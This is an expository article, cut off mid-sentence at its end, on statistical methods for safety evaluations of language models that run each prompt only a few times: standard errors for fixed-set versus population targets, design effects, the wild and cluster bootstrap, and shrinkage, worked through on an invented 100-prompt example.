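# Wild bootstrap intervals and shrinkage in safety evaluations with few trials per prompt

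## What does a failure rate from a few trials per prompt estimate?

In a safety evaluation, an evaluator gives a language model a set of prompts or tasks, checks each response for some unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a cyberattack or leaking a password, and reports how often that behaviour occurred. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can fail a prompt on one run and pass it on the next. Many evaluators therefore run each prompt more than once, but rarely many times, because runs take time and money. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) ran 212 risky coding tasks four times each for 51 combinations of model and agent software. Together with runs of harmless control versions of the tasks, this took about 4,763 hours. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected three responses to each of 400 prompts that tempt a chatbot to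 misuse what it remembers about a user.

Econometricians have long worked with similar data, in panels that follow many people or firms for a few years each. Two of their tools look useful here. The wild bootstrap builds an interval around an estimate by putting random weights on the errors of a fitted model, and shrinkage pulls each unit's noisy estimate toward a common value. A failure rate from a few trials per prompt can estimate several quantities, and whether either tool gives a valid interval depends on which one the interval should contain.

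### The running example

An *item* is one prompt, task or scenario that the evaluator runs repeatedly. A *trial* is one run of the model on an item, scored 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. There are N items and T trials per item. The *item failure probability*, p_i, is the share of trials that would fail if the evaluator could run item i forever.

For a fair number of prompts, this probability is strictly between 0 and 1. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models and had another model label each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. With five random seeds at temperature 1.0 (temperature controls the randomness of word choice), between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word, 4.9% to 12.0% did.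 Some of the variation at temperature 0 comes from the labelling model, so a measured failure probability also includes inconsistency in the labelling.

The example that carries the numbers from here on is an invented evaluation with 100 prompts and 5 trials each:

| Failures in 5 trials | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 84 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

That makes 34 failures in 500 trials, or 6.8%. Fourteen of the 100 prompts have mixed results, which is near the low end of the range Larsen found at temperature 1.0.

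### These prompts, or prompts like them

The *aggregate failure rate* is the average of the item failure probabilities, and it can be taken over two different sets of prompts. The *fixed-set target* is the average over only the 100 prompts in the test. The *population target* is the average over the wider set of prompts from which these 100 came. Running each of the 100 prompts a million times would pin down the fixed-set target almost perfectly but leave the population target uncertain, because a different 100 prompts from the wider set would have had different failure probabilities.

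*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction for tests of ability. It uses *benchmark accuracy* for performance on a fixed benchmark and *generalized accuracy* for performance on all potential test items similar to the benchmark's. Counting failures instead of correct answers turns these into the fixed-set target and the population target, respectively. Evaluators often report one number without deciding which of the two they mean, according to NIST's summary, *New Report*. The choice matters for conclusions because two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

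Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, thinks people rarely care about the fixed set of questions itself. Wang's exceptions are tests where those particular questions matter, such as a driving theory exam with published questions or a set of important open problems. Suppose two models answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. The second model is certainly better on those questions. But the first could easily score higher on another 100 questions of the same kind, since the random choice of questions alone moves a score near 50 by about 5 questions.

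The case for the population target is weaker in safety work. A developer checking whether a new model version still fails on a list of known attacks has good reason to care about that particular list. The population target also requires an assumption about where the prompts came from. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that questions are random draws from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population". Safety prompts seldom arise that way. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for prompts on which models fail and kept the most productive ones. Feng and colleagues tuned their tasks so that a small model would cause harm on them where possible. An analyst can still compute a population interval for such a benchmark, but it describes the prompts that the same construction process might have produced if repeated, rather than the traffic of a deployed product.

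### Three standard errors from the same 34 failures

If the evaluator repeated the whole study many times, the reported rate would be 6.8% in one study, perhaps 5.9% in the next and 8.1% in the one after. The *standard error* is the typical distance of these rates from their mean. Its square is the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. Statisticians prefer to calculate with variances because the variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, and the average of n independent quantities that each have variance v has variance v/n.

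For the fixed-set target, only the randomness of the trials matters, because every repetition would use the same 100 prompts. A trial that fails with probability p_i has variance p_i(1 − p_i), which is largest at p_i = 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain. Substituting the observed share of failures for the unknown p_i underestimates this variance on average, because the five outcomes lie closer to their own mean than to p_i. Multiplying by T/(T − 1), here 5/4, removes this bias.

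- A prompt with 1 or 4 failures contributes 0.2 × 0.8 × 5/4 = 0.20. There are nine of these.
- A prompt with 2 or 3 failures contributes 0.4 × 0.6 × 5/4 = 0.30. There are five.
- A prompt with 0 or 5 failures contributes nothing.

The contributions sum to 3.3, so the average *within-item variance* is 0.033. Dividing by 500 trials gives 0.000066, and the square root is 0.0081, or 0.81 percentage points.

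The 84 clean prompts add nothing to the estimated uncertainty, although some of them surely have a small chance of failing. Overestimates of variance for prompts that do show failures offset these underestimates. A prompt with a 2% failure probability shows a failure in about one study in ten, and then it contributes at least 0.20, roughly ten times its true variance of 0.0196.

Many people would first ignore the prompts and treat the 500 trials as independent draws with a failure probability of 6.8%. The variance of the rate is then 0.068 × 0.932 / 500, and the standard error is 1.13 percentage points. Miller warns against this pooling because several answers to the same question are not independent draws, and *GYROval* (2026) lists it under Hurlbert's term "sacrificial pseudoreplication". *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) still recommends the pooled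 formula for confidence intervals, although the paper also derives a variance that contradicts it.

The right unit for the population target is the prompt, so each of the 100 prompts contributes one number, its average over trials. This average is 0 for 84 prompts, 0.2 for eight, and so on up to 1 for two. The squared distances of these averages from their mean, 0.068, sum to 3.70. Dividing by N − 1 = 99 gives a variance of 0.0373 for a single prompt's average. Dividing that by 100 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.93 percentage points.

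The usual *95% interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which an average of many independent draws roughly follows a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. *Coverage* is the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true value. An interval that claims 95% coverage but has only 75% misses the true value in 25% of studies instead of 5%. The last two columns below give each interval's coverage for each target, assuming the bell curve is exact and the standard errors above are the true ones.

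| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval | Covers fixed-set target | Covers population target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-item variance | 0.81 points | 6.8% ± 1.6 | 95% | 59% |
| All 500 trials pooled | 1.13 points | 6.8% ± 2.2 | 99% | 75% |
| Spread of item averages | 1.93 points | 6.8% ± 3.8 | over 99.9% | 95% |

The pooled interval is too wide for the fixed set of prompts and too narrow for the wider population they came from. The interval from the item averages is safe for the fixed set, but well over twice as wide as it needs to be. NIST also found in real data that the standard error from the spread of results was valid for generalized accuracy but larger than necessary for benchmark accuracy.

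The bell curve is also an approximation. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many evaluations with a known true rate and counted how often the standard interval contained it. With 100 questions and one answer each, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower with fewer questions. The approximation is even worse when failures are rare, so the 95% figures in the table are a best case.

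### Why more trials stop helping

The population standard error has two sources, and they respond differently to effort. Write σ_b² for the *between-item variance*, the variance of the true failure probabilities across prompts, and σ_w² for the within-item variance. When the prompts are independent draws, the variance of the reported rate is

σ_b² / N + σ_w² / (N × T).

T appears only in the second term. In the example, σ_w² is 0.033. The variance of the item averages, 0.0373, includes both σ_b² and a fifth of σ_w², so σ_b² is about 0.0373 − 0.0066 = 0.0307. Doubling the trials from 5 to 10 per prompt lowers the population standard error from 1.93 to 1.85 points. More trials per prompt could not lower it below 1.75 points, whereas the fixed-set standard error keeps falling toward zero. If the evaluator had run the same 500 trials on 500 different prompts, once each, the pooled formula would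 have been correct and the population standard error would have been about 1.13 points.

On real benchmarks, adding items can reduce the standard error more than adding trials per item. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses 100 templates for school mathematics problems, with 20 variants each. The templates correspond to items and the variants to trials. It reports that going from 5 variants to 10 reduced the standard error by 6%, going from 10 to 20 reduced it by 3%, and adding any number of further variants could reduce it by at most another 3.4%. Halving the error would take about 400 templates. Mustahsan and colleagues report that, with 400 trials in total and a between-item variance five times the within-item variance, 100 items with 4 trials each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 items with 40 trials each.

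The *intraclass correlation*, rho, condenses the split into one number, the share of the variance of single outcomes that is due to differences between items:

rho = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²) = 0.0307 / 0.0637 ≈ 0.48.

Rho ranges from 0, where every prompt has the same failure probability and all 500 trials are independent evidence, to 1, where each prompt always fails or always passes and four of its five trials add no information. Mustahsan and colleagues measured values between 0.30 and 0.77 on two benchmarks for AI agents, mostly with 64 trials per question, so 0.48 is an ordinary value. They estimate σ_b² as the variance of the per-question averages, without the subtraction above. Omitting the subtraction hardly matters with 64 trials, but with 5 it would raise 0.48 to 0.53.

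Two tests with the same average can have quite different correlations. NIST mentions two tasks on which the models it tested scored about 83%, one with questions about small tables of data and one about the validity of logical arguments. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, and their scores varied more from one table question to another.

The *design effect* turns rho into a correction for the pooled variance:

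design effect = 1 + (T − 1) × rho = 1 + 4 × 0.48 ≈ 2.9.

The true population variance is 2.9 times the pooled variance, so the standard error is larger by a factor of about 1.7, the square root of 2.9, and rises from 1.13 to 1.93 percentage points. The 500 trials therefore give as much information about the population as about 170 independent trials would. Survey statisticians devised the formula for people sampled in groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, applies it to prompts grouped by a shared template or code repository, one level above trials grouped by prompt.

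Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to make repeated trials agree. If the probabilities of a correct answer to a set of yes-or-no questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the between-item variance is 1/12. At temperature 0 each probability becomes 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, and the between-item variance triples to 1/4. Repeated trials no longer vary, but the part of the variance that no number of trials can remove has grown. The model at temperature 0 may also fail at a different rate from the model that users interact with.

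Five trials per prompt are still enough for a valid population interval, as are three or even one. Each item average reflects two random steps, the draw of a prompt and the outcomes of its T trials. If the prompts are independent draws from one population, the item averages are too, and the variance among them already includes both sources of noise in the right proportion. The estimated variance therefore converges to the true one as N grows, whatever T is, which makes it a *consistent* estimate. This doesn't require an accurate estimate of any single p_i. The fixed-set standard error, by contrast, requires at least two trials per item, because within-item variance can't be estimated from one.

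### The ordinary bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces these formulas with simulation. The analyst treats the data as if they were the population, draws new data sets from them at random, and looks at how much the estimate varies. For the population target, the analyst draws 100 prompts with replacement from the original 100, keeping each prompt's five outcomes together. Some prompts appear more than once in the new data set and others not at all. The failure rate of that data set is one bootstrap result. After 10,000 repetitions, the analyst removes the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results, and the range of the rest is the 95% interval. This method is called the *pairs bootstrap over items*. In the running example, its results have a standard deviation of 1.92 points, consistent with the formula.

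The bootstrap standard error depends on what the analyst resamples. Resampling the 500 trials individually repeats the mistake of pooling them and gives 1.13 points. Keeping all 100 prompts and resampling only the five trials within each estimates the standard error for a fixed set of prompts, but gives 0.73 points instead of 0.81 because the variance lacks the factor of 5/4 from the derivation above.

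*PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports both intervals for one data set, though it tests ability rather than safety and uses graded scores instead of counting failures. One agent attempted 26 engineering design tasks three times each and averaged 0.316. Redrawing runs within each task, with the tasks fixed, gave an interval from 0.305 to 0.326. Redrawing the tasks as well gave 0.230 to 0.400, which is eight times as wide. The intraclass correlation was 0.93, so nearly all of the uncertainty about the agent's average on tasks of this kind came from having only 26 of them. The first interval is probably too narrow even for the agent's average on these 26 tasks. With three runs per task, redrawing runs understates the variance by a factor of 3/2, which makes the interval about 18% too short and would reduce its coverage from 95% to roughly 89%.

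Bowyer and colleagues found that ordinary bootstrap intervals, like those based on the normal distribution, contain the true value too rarely in small samples. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions and recommends it only when the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. Bootstraps are still worth considering for an estimate that shrinks items toward a common value, because that estimator is complicated in a way that a plain failure rate is not.

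### Other things one may want an interval for

The aggregate rate is the easiest of four quantities that readers of an evaluation tend to ask about.

A *difference between two models* on the same prompts is often even easier to estimate. The analyst subtracts one model's item average from the other's on each prompt and works with the 100 differences. Prompts that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, so much of the between-item variance cancels. Wang compared very many model pairs and found that the remaining noise typically comes more from trials than from items. Extra trials therefore make comparisons more precise even where they do little for a single rate. On HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models has a standard error of about 6 points. Pairing alone reduces it to 4, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated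 answers reduces it to between 1 and 2.

*One prompt's failure probability* is much harder to estimate, because the other 99 prompts provide no direct evidence about it. A prompt that fails 20% of the time will pass all five trials in about a third of studies. Adding prompts helps only if the analyst assumes that the prompts resemble each other, and shrinkage is one way to make that assumption.

The *share of items above a threshold*, for instance the share of prompts that fail more than half the time, is hard to estimate from a few trials per prompt. In the example, 5 of the 100 prompts failed at least three of their five trials. But a prompt with a true failure probability of 30% does that in 16% of studies, and a prompt with a probability of 60% often fails fewer than three. The observed averages are more spread out than the true probabilities (a variance of 0.0373 against 0.0307). Adding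 prompts only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong share, so correcting it this way requires more trials per prompt.

Instead of this share, published safety benchmarks often report the share of prompts that fail at least once in a few trials. Feng and colleagues count a task as compromised if any of its four runs causes harm, and Pulipaka and colleagues count a prompt as failed if any of three responses does. This rule makes sense because one harmful act can be enough to do damage. With five trials, it gives the running example a failure rate of 16% rather than 6.8%. An analyst who uses the rule cannot make the pooling mistake, because each prompt has only one result. However, the rate being estimated depends on the number of trials, T. A prompt that fails 10% of the time counts as failed in 41% of studies with five trials and in 65% of studies with ten. The 20.9% that Feng and colleagues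 report for Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code is a rate for four attempts, so comparing it with an average failure rate, or with a rate for three attempts, requires knowing how the failures were distributed over the tasks.

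## How does the wild bootstrap work, and which uncertainty does it reproduce?

The wild bootstrap makes new data sets by keeping all 100 prompts and changing their outcomes, whereas the pairs bootstrap over items drops some prompts and repeats others. The analyst fits a model, multiplies each of its errors by a random weight, adds the results back to the fitted values and recomputes the failure rate. On the running data this gives a standard error of 0.73, 1.13 or 1.92 percentage points, depending on the fitted model and on whether the five trials of a prompt share a weight.

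### Why the method uses random weights

A regression model splits each outcome into a *fitted value*, which is the model's prediction, and a *residual*, which is the difference between the outcome and the prediction. An older method, the residual bootstrap, pools all the residuals and adds one drawn at random, with replacement, to each fitted value. This makes sense only if all observations are equally noisy. Unequal noise, called *heteroskedasticity*, is common in economic data. Pass-or-fail trials are also heteroskedastic when prompts differ in failure probability, because a trial's variance depends on that probability.

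Wu (1986) showed in *Jackknife, Bootstrap and Other Resampling Methods in Regression Analysis* that two bootstrap methods gave biased variance estimates, and proposed a way of resampling residuals that allows for unequal noise. Liu (1988) studied the method's second-order properties, or its accuracy beyond the usual bell-curve approximation, in *Bootstrap Procedures under some Non-I.I.D. Models*. Mammen (1993) examined models whose number of parameters grows with the sample size in *Bootstrap and Wild Bootstrap for High Dimensional Linear Models*. According to the survey *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018), Mammen also showed that the wild bootstrap can improve on the bell-curve approximation.

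The method works because each residual stays with its own trial, so trials with larger residuals get larger errors in every simulated data set. A single squared residual is a very poor estimate of that trial's variance, but a standard error depends on the sum of many squared residuals, so much of the inaccuracy averages out.

Unequal noise matters less for an overall failure rate than this history suggests. When every prompt has the same number of trials, every residual has the same influence on the average, so shuffling the residuals doesn't change the standard error. The residual bootstrap and the wild bootstrap therefore give the same standard error for the overall rate in the running data, but their standard errors can differ for a subset of the prompts. Suppose the 14 prompts with mixed results all belong to one category of 20 prompts. For the failure rate on exactly those 20 prompts,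 the wild bootstrap gives a standard error of 3.6 points, while the residual bootstrap gives 1.6 because it spreads the noise over all 100 prompts.

### The algorithm for a failure rate

Write y_it for the outcome of trial t on item i. The model is

y_it = μ + α_i + e_it,

where μ is the common value, α_i is the item effect and e_it is the error. Least squares, the usual method of fitting, chooses the values that make the sum of squared residuals as small as possible. If the analyst lets every item have its own effect, the fitted value for a prompt is that prompt's average over its five trials. If the analyst sets all item effects to zero, the fitted value is 6.8% for every prompt. Write m_i for the fitted value in either case.

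1. Fit the model and record m_i for each prompt.
2. Compute the residual y_it − m_i for each trial.
3. Draw random weights with mean 0 and variance 1, and multiply the residuals by them.
4. Add the reweighted residuals to the fitted values. This gives 500 rebuilt outcomes.
5. Refit the model to the rebuilt outcomes. For the aggregate failure rate, this amounts to averaging them.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times, for instance 9,999 times, and read off the interval.

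The simplest weight is the *Rademacher* weight, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If a prompt failed one of five trials and the fitted value is its own average of 0.2, the failed trial has a residual of 0.8 and each of the others has −0.2. A weight of +1 returns the failed trial to its original outcome of 1, and a weight of −1 changes it to 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is impossible for a real trial. The impossible value does not harm the standard error of an average, which depends only on the size of the errors.

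Step 6 has two common versions. For the *percentile interval*, the analyst sorts the 9,999 failure rates and takes the 250th and the 9,750th as the ends. The *studentized interval* takes more work. For every rebuilt data set, the analyst also recomputes the standard error, and then divides the distance between the new rate and the original rate by it. This gives 9,999 ratios. If c_low and c_high are the 250th and 9,750th ratios in order, the interval runs from

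rate − SE × c_high to rate − SE × c_low,

where SE is the standard error from the original data. The ordinary formula uses 1.96 and −1.96 in place of c_high and c_low. MacKinnon (2020), in *Wild Cluster Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, found in simulations that studentized intervals almost always had better coverage than the ordinary intervals. A slower method did better still. It tests candidate values for the end of the interval one at a time and rebuilds the data as if each candidate were true.

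Li (2025), in *Wild Bootstrap Inference for Linear Regressions with Many Covariates*, also recommends studentizing instead of using the percentile method, again based on simulations.

### Which weights to draw

For least squares, the weights need a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The mean of 0 centres the rebuilt data on the fitted model, and the variance of 1 makes the average square of each rebuilt error equal to the square of the residual it came from. Other estimators, such as quantile regression, need weights that meet different conditions.

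Ideally the weights would also preserve both the skewness of the residuals and the heaviness of their tails, but no distribution can do this. The cube and the fourth power of the weight would both have to average 1, as the square does. If the square and the fourth power both average 1, the square never varies, so the weight is always +1 or −1. The cube then equals the weight itself, which averages 0.

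The analyst therefore has to choose which moment to preserve. Rademacher weights do not preserve skewness. Mammen proposed a weight that does, equal to −0.618 with probability 0.724 and 1.618 otherwise, but its fourth power averages 2 instead of the 1 needed to preserve the fourth moment. MacKinnon compared six kinds of weights in simulations with 9 to 30 groups of observations and 400,000 repetitions per setting. Rademacher weights always gave the most accurate coverage and Mammen's two-point weights the least accurate, with normally distributed weights in between.

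*How Reliable are Bootstrap-based Heteroskedasticity Robust Tests?* (2020) examined many combinations of test statistic and wild bootstrap and found that none is guaranteed to avoid rejecting true hypotheses too often. Its results also cast doubt on the general preference for Rademacher weights. *MATS* (2017), a paper on comparing group averages, reports similar results with Rademacher and normal weights. For an average over 100 prompts, the choice of weight distribution probably matters much less than which trials share a weight.

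### Own averages and a separate weight for each trial

If the analyst keeps the item effects, so that each prompt's fitted value is its own average, and draws 500 independent weights, the rebuilt data sets represent repeated runs of the same 100 prompts. They therefore reproduce the uncertainty about the fixed-set target. *MATS* uses the same construction for its groups.

The squared residuals sum to 0.8 for a prompt with one or four failures and to 1.2 for a prompt with two or three. There are nine prompts in the first group and five in the second, so the total is 13.2. The bootstrap failure rate therefore has a variance of 13.2 / 500² and a standard deviation of 0.73 percentage points.

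The other 86 prompts failed either none or all of their trials, so their residuals are all zero. The residuals stay zero when multiplied by any weight, so these prompts have the same results in all 9,999 data sets. All of the variation comes from the 14 mixed prompts. This is tolerable for the overall rate, because the variance estimates for mixed prompts are too high often enough to make up for the zero estimates for the others. But if every prompt in a category passed every trial, that category's interval has zero width.

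The correct fixed-set standard error is 0.81 points, so 0.73 is too small by a factor of √(4/5), or √((T − 1)/T) in general. This happens because each outcome pulls its prompt's average toward itself. With T trials per prompt, this pull, called *leverage*, is 1/T, so the expected squared residual is only (1 − 1/T) times the true variance. If the estimate followed a bell curve exactly, an uncorrected 95% interval would cover the fixed-set target about 92% of the time with five trials per prompt and about 83% of the time with two.

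Modugno and Giannerini (2015), in *The wild bootstrap for multilevel models*, describe the standard correction of dividing each residual by √(1 − leverage) before reweighting it. Here this multiplies every residual by √(5/4) and the variance by T/(T − 1), which raises the standard error to 0.81. They also mention dividing by (1 − leverage) itself, which overcorrects for this average and gives 0.91. Studentizing also solves the problem, as long as the standard error formula includes the factor T/(T − 1). The spread of the rebuilt rates and their recomputed standard errors are then too small by about the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, so the interval is roughly ±1.6 points, which is correct.

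Adding prompts would not remove the shortfall, because each new prompt adds one parameter and T observations, so the ratio of parameters to observations stays at 1/T. Li cites Mammen's condition that the standard wild bootstrap needs this ratio to fall toward zero as the data grow. Li's remedy multiplies the residuals by a factor that compares the usual variance estimate with one that remains accurate when there are many parameters. For a plain average with T trials per prompt, the same comparison gives exactly √(T/(T − 1)).

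Li also simulated regressions with 100 observations and counted how often a test rejected a true hypothesis, which should happen 5% of the time. With the usual robust standard errors, the test rejected it 7.1% of the time when the ratio of parameters to observations was 0.1, 9.7% at 0.2 and 18.6% at 0.5. Those ratios correspond to ten, five and two trials per prompt. With Li's modified wild bootstrap and Rademacher weights, the rejection rate stayed between 3.3% and 4.4% for every ratio from 0.1 to 0.9.

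This version cannot work with one trial per prompt. Each prompt's average is then its only outcome, so all residuals are zero and the bootstrap returns the same failure rate every time. The leverage correction doesn't help, because the leverage is 1 and the correction would divide zero by zero. The same problem can arise even if an evaluation ran each prompt several times. For example, an analyst who has only the any-of-three verdicts of Pulipaka and colleagues has one outcome per prompt.

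### A common value and a separate weight for each trial

Now suppose the analyst sets all the item effects to zero and still draws 500 independent weights. The fitted value is then 6.8% for every prompt, so a failed trial has a residual of 0.932 and a passed trial has one of −0.068. The clean prompts now have nonzero residuals, so they contribute to the variation.

The squared residuals now sum to 31.7, and the standard error is 1.13 points. Pooling the 500 trials and ignoring the prompts gives the same figure, and both methods miss the differences between prompts. If a prompt failed all five trials, its residuals are all 0.932, which is good evidence that the prompt differs from the average. Independent weights make some of these residuals positive and others negative, so they largely cancel, and the rebuilt data contain 500 unrelated trials with no hard prompts.

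### A common value and one weight for each prompt

Economists had the same problem with *clusters*, groups such as people in the same state or pupils in the same school, whose errors tend to be correlated. Even a weak correlation can produce many false positives when the clusters are large. MacKinnon cites an experiment on more than 500,000 income records, with an intraclass correlation of only about 0.032, in which researchers tested the effects of laws that had never existed. Using standard errors that ignored the clusters, they found a "significant" effect more than 67% of the time instead of 5%.

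In 2008 Cameron, Gelbach and Miller adapted the wild bootstrap to clustered data. Their *wild cluster bootstrap* gives all the residuals in a cluster the same random weight. Large residuals that occur together stay together, so the rebuilt data preserve both the unequal noise and the correlation within each cluster. Modugno and Giannerini propose essentially the same step for multilevel data. Each group gets its own independent weight because errors depend on each other within a group but not across groups.

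In the running example, each prompt is a cluster. The analyst sets every fitted value to 6.8% and draws 100 weights, one per prompt. The residuals of the prompt that failed five times now share one weight, so they add up to either +4.66 or −4.66. The resulting standard error of 1.92 points measures the uncertainty about the population target. The formula based on the spread of item averages gives 1.93 because it divides by N − 1 instead of N. MacKinnon discusses a leverage correction for whole clusters that would close this gap.

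The two prompts that failed every trial contribute 47% of the variance here, but they would contribute nothing if each prompt kept its own average. Their large contribution is reasonable when the target is the population of prompts, since another draw of 100 might easily contain none like them, or four.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses weights in the same way to evaluate systems whose developers have tried many prompts or configurations and kept the promising ones. The method draws one normally distributed weight per benchmark item, to imitate a fresh draw of items, and applies it to the item's estimated contribution to the final score. Each item's weight is the same for every system under comparison, which preserves the gain in precision from pairing. Without the steps that deal with the search over configurations, the procedure for a single average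 would be the wild cluster bootstrap with normal weights.

### Shrinkage moves the standard error, but not to the population value

A prompt's own average and the common value are the two ends of a scale, and shrinkage puts the fitted value somewhere in between. For simplicity, suppose the analyst moves every prompt the same fraction λ of the way from its own average to 6.8%. This leaves the overall rate unchanged. With a separate weight for each trial, the variance of the bootstrap rate is

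(13.2 + 18.5 × λ²) / 500²,

where 13.2 comes from differences between trials of the same prompt and 18.5 from differences between prompts. With one weight per prompt, the standard error is simply λ times 1.92 points.

| Shrinkage toward 6.8% | Separate weight for each trial | One weight for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 0.73 points | 0 |
| Half (λ = 0.5) | 0.84 points | 0.96 points |
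| Complete (λ = 1) | 1.13 points | 1.92 points |

The first row has a zero because residuals around a prompt's own average always sum to zero, so a shared weight changes the prompt's individual outcomes but not their average.

When an analyst draws weights by trial, adding shrinkage therefore raises the standard error from slightly below the correct fixed-set value toward the pooled value. Even complete shrinkage raises it only to 1.13, far below the 1.93 needed for the population target. At λ of about 0.42, it equals the correct fixed-set value of 0.81, but only because two unrelated errors offset each other.

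For a percentile interval to cover the population target, the bootstrap must draw one weight per prompt, and the residuals must include the full differences between prompts. The analyst therefore has to measure the residuals from the common value. If the fit has absorbed half of each difference into the item effects, the standard error is half as large as it should be. An analyst can still report shrunken estimates for the individual prompts, but the bootstrap for the overall rate shouldn't take its residuals from them.

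Studentizing complicates this rule because the interval's width also depends on the standard error in the formula. Suppose the analyst uses the common value and separate weights for each trial, but calculates every standard error from the spread of item averages. The trials in the rebuilt data are independent, so the spread of the rates and the recomputed standard errors are both about 1.13 points. The ratios are then close to a standard bell curve, with c_low and c_high near −1.96 and 1.96. Multiplying these by the original standard error of 1.93 gives about ±3.8 points, which is the correct population interval. With the pooled standard error of 1.13, the same weights would give ±2.2. A percentile interval can't be corrected this way because its formula has no standard error.

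### Comparison with resampling whole prompts

For a plain average, the wild bootstrap with a common value and one weight per prompt has exactly the same variance as the pairs bootstrap over items. In both, the variance is the sum of the squared distances between the item averages and 6.8%, divided by N². Both give 1.92 points.

Most prompts in the example never fail and a few fail often, so the item averages are heavily skewed. The pairs bootstrap retains that skewness, and its percentile interval runs from about 3.4% to 10.8%. The wild bootstrap with Rademacher weights instead produces a symmetric distribution, and its interval runs from about 3.1% to 10.5%. Studentizing widens this interval only slightly, to 6.8% ± 3.8 percentage points. Mammen's weights would restore the skewness, but MacKinnon found that they give poorer coverage.

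The analyst also has to choose a level when resampling, just as when drawing weights. Modugno and Giannerini advise resampling whole individuals when the data are repeated measurements of people, but resampling people within each country when the groups are countries. By the same reasoning, an evaluator would resample whole prompts if they are a sample from a wider set, but resample trials within each prompt if only the prompts on this list matter.

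The ordinary pairs bootstrap can fail badly when there are many parameters per observation. In *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, El Karoui and Purdom (2016) studied intervals for a single regression coefficient. They found that as the number of parameters approached the number of observations, the residual bootstrap understated the uncertainty and the pairs bootstrap greatly overstated it. An average failure rate avoids this problem because it is one parameter estimated from 100 independent prompts.

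For that average, the pairs bootstrap over prompts is simpler, and there is little reason to prefer the wild bootstrap. The wild bootstrap becomes more attractive when the analyst wants to re-estimate every prompt's effect in each simulated data set. The pairs bootstrap resamples whole prompts, so it leaves out about 37 of the 100 each time, and the effects of those prompts can't be estimated. The wild bootstrap keeps all 100 prompts, with five trials each, so the analyst can repeat a fit with shrinkage on every simulated data set.

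## What does shrinking item effects toward a common value do to the estimates?

A prompt's average is a poor estimate of its failure probability. With the within-item variance of 0.033 from the running example and five trials per prompt, the typical error of a prompt's average is √(0.033/5), or 8.1 percentage points. Replacing all 100 averages with the overall 6.8% would remove that noise, but the typical error would then be 17.5 points, because the true probabilities differ that much. Shrinkage moves each average only part of the way toward the overall value, which reduces noise but adds some bias.

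Abadie and Kasy (2017), in *The Risk of Machine Learning*, trace shrinkage to a result that James and Stein published in 1961. When three or more means are measured with equal, normally distributed noise, some shrinkage estimator has a lower total squared error than the raw averages, whatever the true means are. The guarantee applies only to the total, so the estimate for an individual item can still get worse.

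### Shrinkage in panel data

Econometricians took up shrinkage for a different purpose. Koenker (2004), in *Quantile Regression for Longitudinal Data*, was interested in the effects of covariates, for example how much a training programme changes earnings. Panel models often give each person a separate effect, to account for stable traits that the data don't record. As Koenker points out, estimating a large number of these effects can make the estimates for the covariates much noisier. Koenker's remedy was to keep the individual effects but add a penalty on their size. For a single quantile, the estimator minimizes

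Σ_i Σ_t ρ_τ(y_it − x_it β − α_i) + λ Σ_i |α_i|,

where x_it is the covariate, β is its slope and ρ_τ is the loss function of quantile regression. With τ = 0.5 the model describes the median outcome, and other values of τ give other quantiles. Here λ is the strength of the penalty, not the fraction by which an estimate moves. At λ = 0 every person has an unrestricted effect, and a large enough λ sets all the effects to zero.

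L'Hour, Paul-Delvaux and Saleille (2015), in *Quantile regression for panel data*, complain that Koenker gave little guidance on choosing λ. In Koenker's theory, shrinkage weakens as T, the number of observations per person, grows. The penalty on each person is weighed against T loss terms, so its relative strength depends on λ/T, which falls because λ grows only about as fast as √T. This resolves the contradiction L'Hour et al. see in λ growing with T when more observations per person should make shrinkage less necessary.

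*Robust penalized quantile regression estimation for panel data* (Lamarche, 2010) chooses the λ that minimizes the estimated variance of the slopes. Minimizing variance alone is sensible only if shrinkage adds no bias. Lamarche showed that this holds in large samples when the individual effects come from a distribution with a median of zero. But if the individual effects are related to the covariates, shrinking them biases the slopes. *Penalized Quantile Regression Estimation for a Model with Endogenous Individual Effects* (Lamarche, 2008) showed that as λ increases, the variance falls to a single minimum and then rises.

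An evaluator who wants a failure rate needs the item effects as part of the answer, rather than treating them as a nuisance, and may have no covariates. Quantiles are also of little use for pass-or-fail outcomes, since the median of 500 trials with 34 failures is 0. The natural adaptation is to replace the quantile loss with squared error, which targets averages. The R package *pqrfe* by Danilevicz, Reisen and Bondon (2025) offers Lasso-penalized effects with either loss.

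### Two penalties and their solutions

With squared error and a common value μ that carries no penalty, the Lasso-type estimator minimizes

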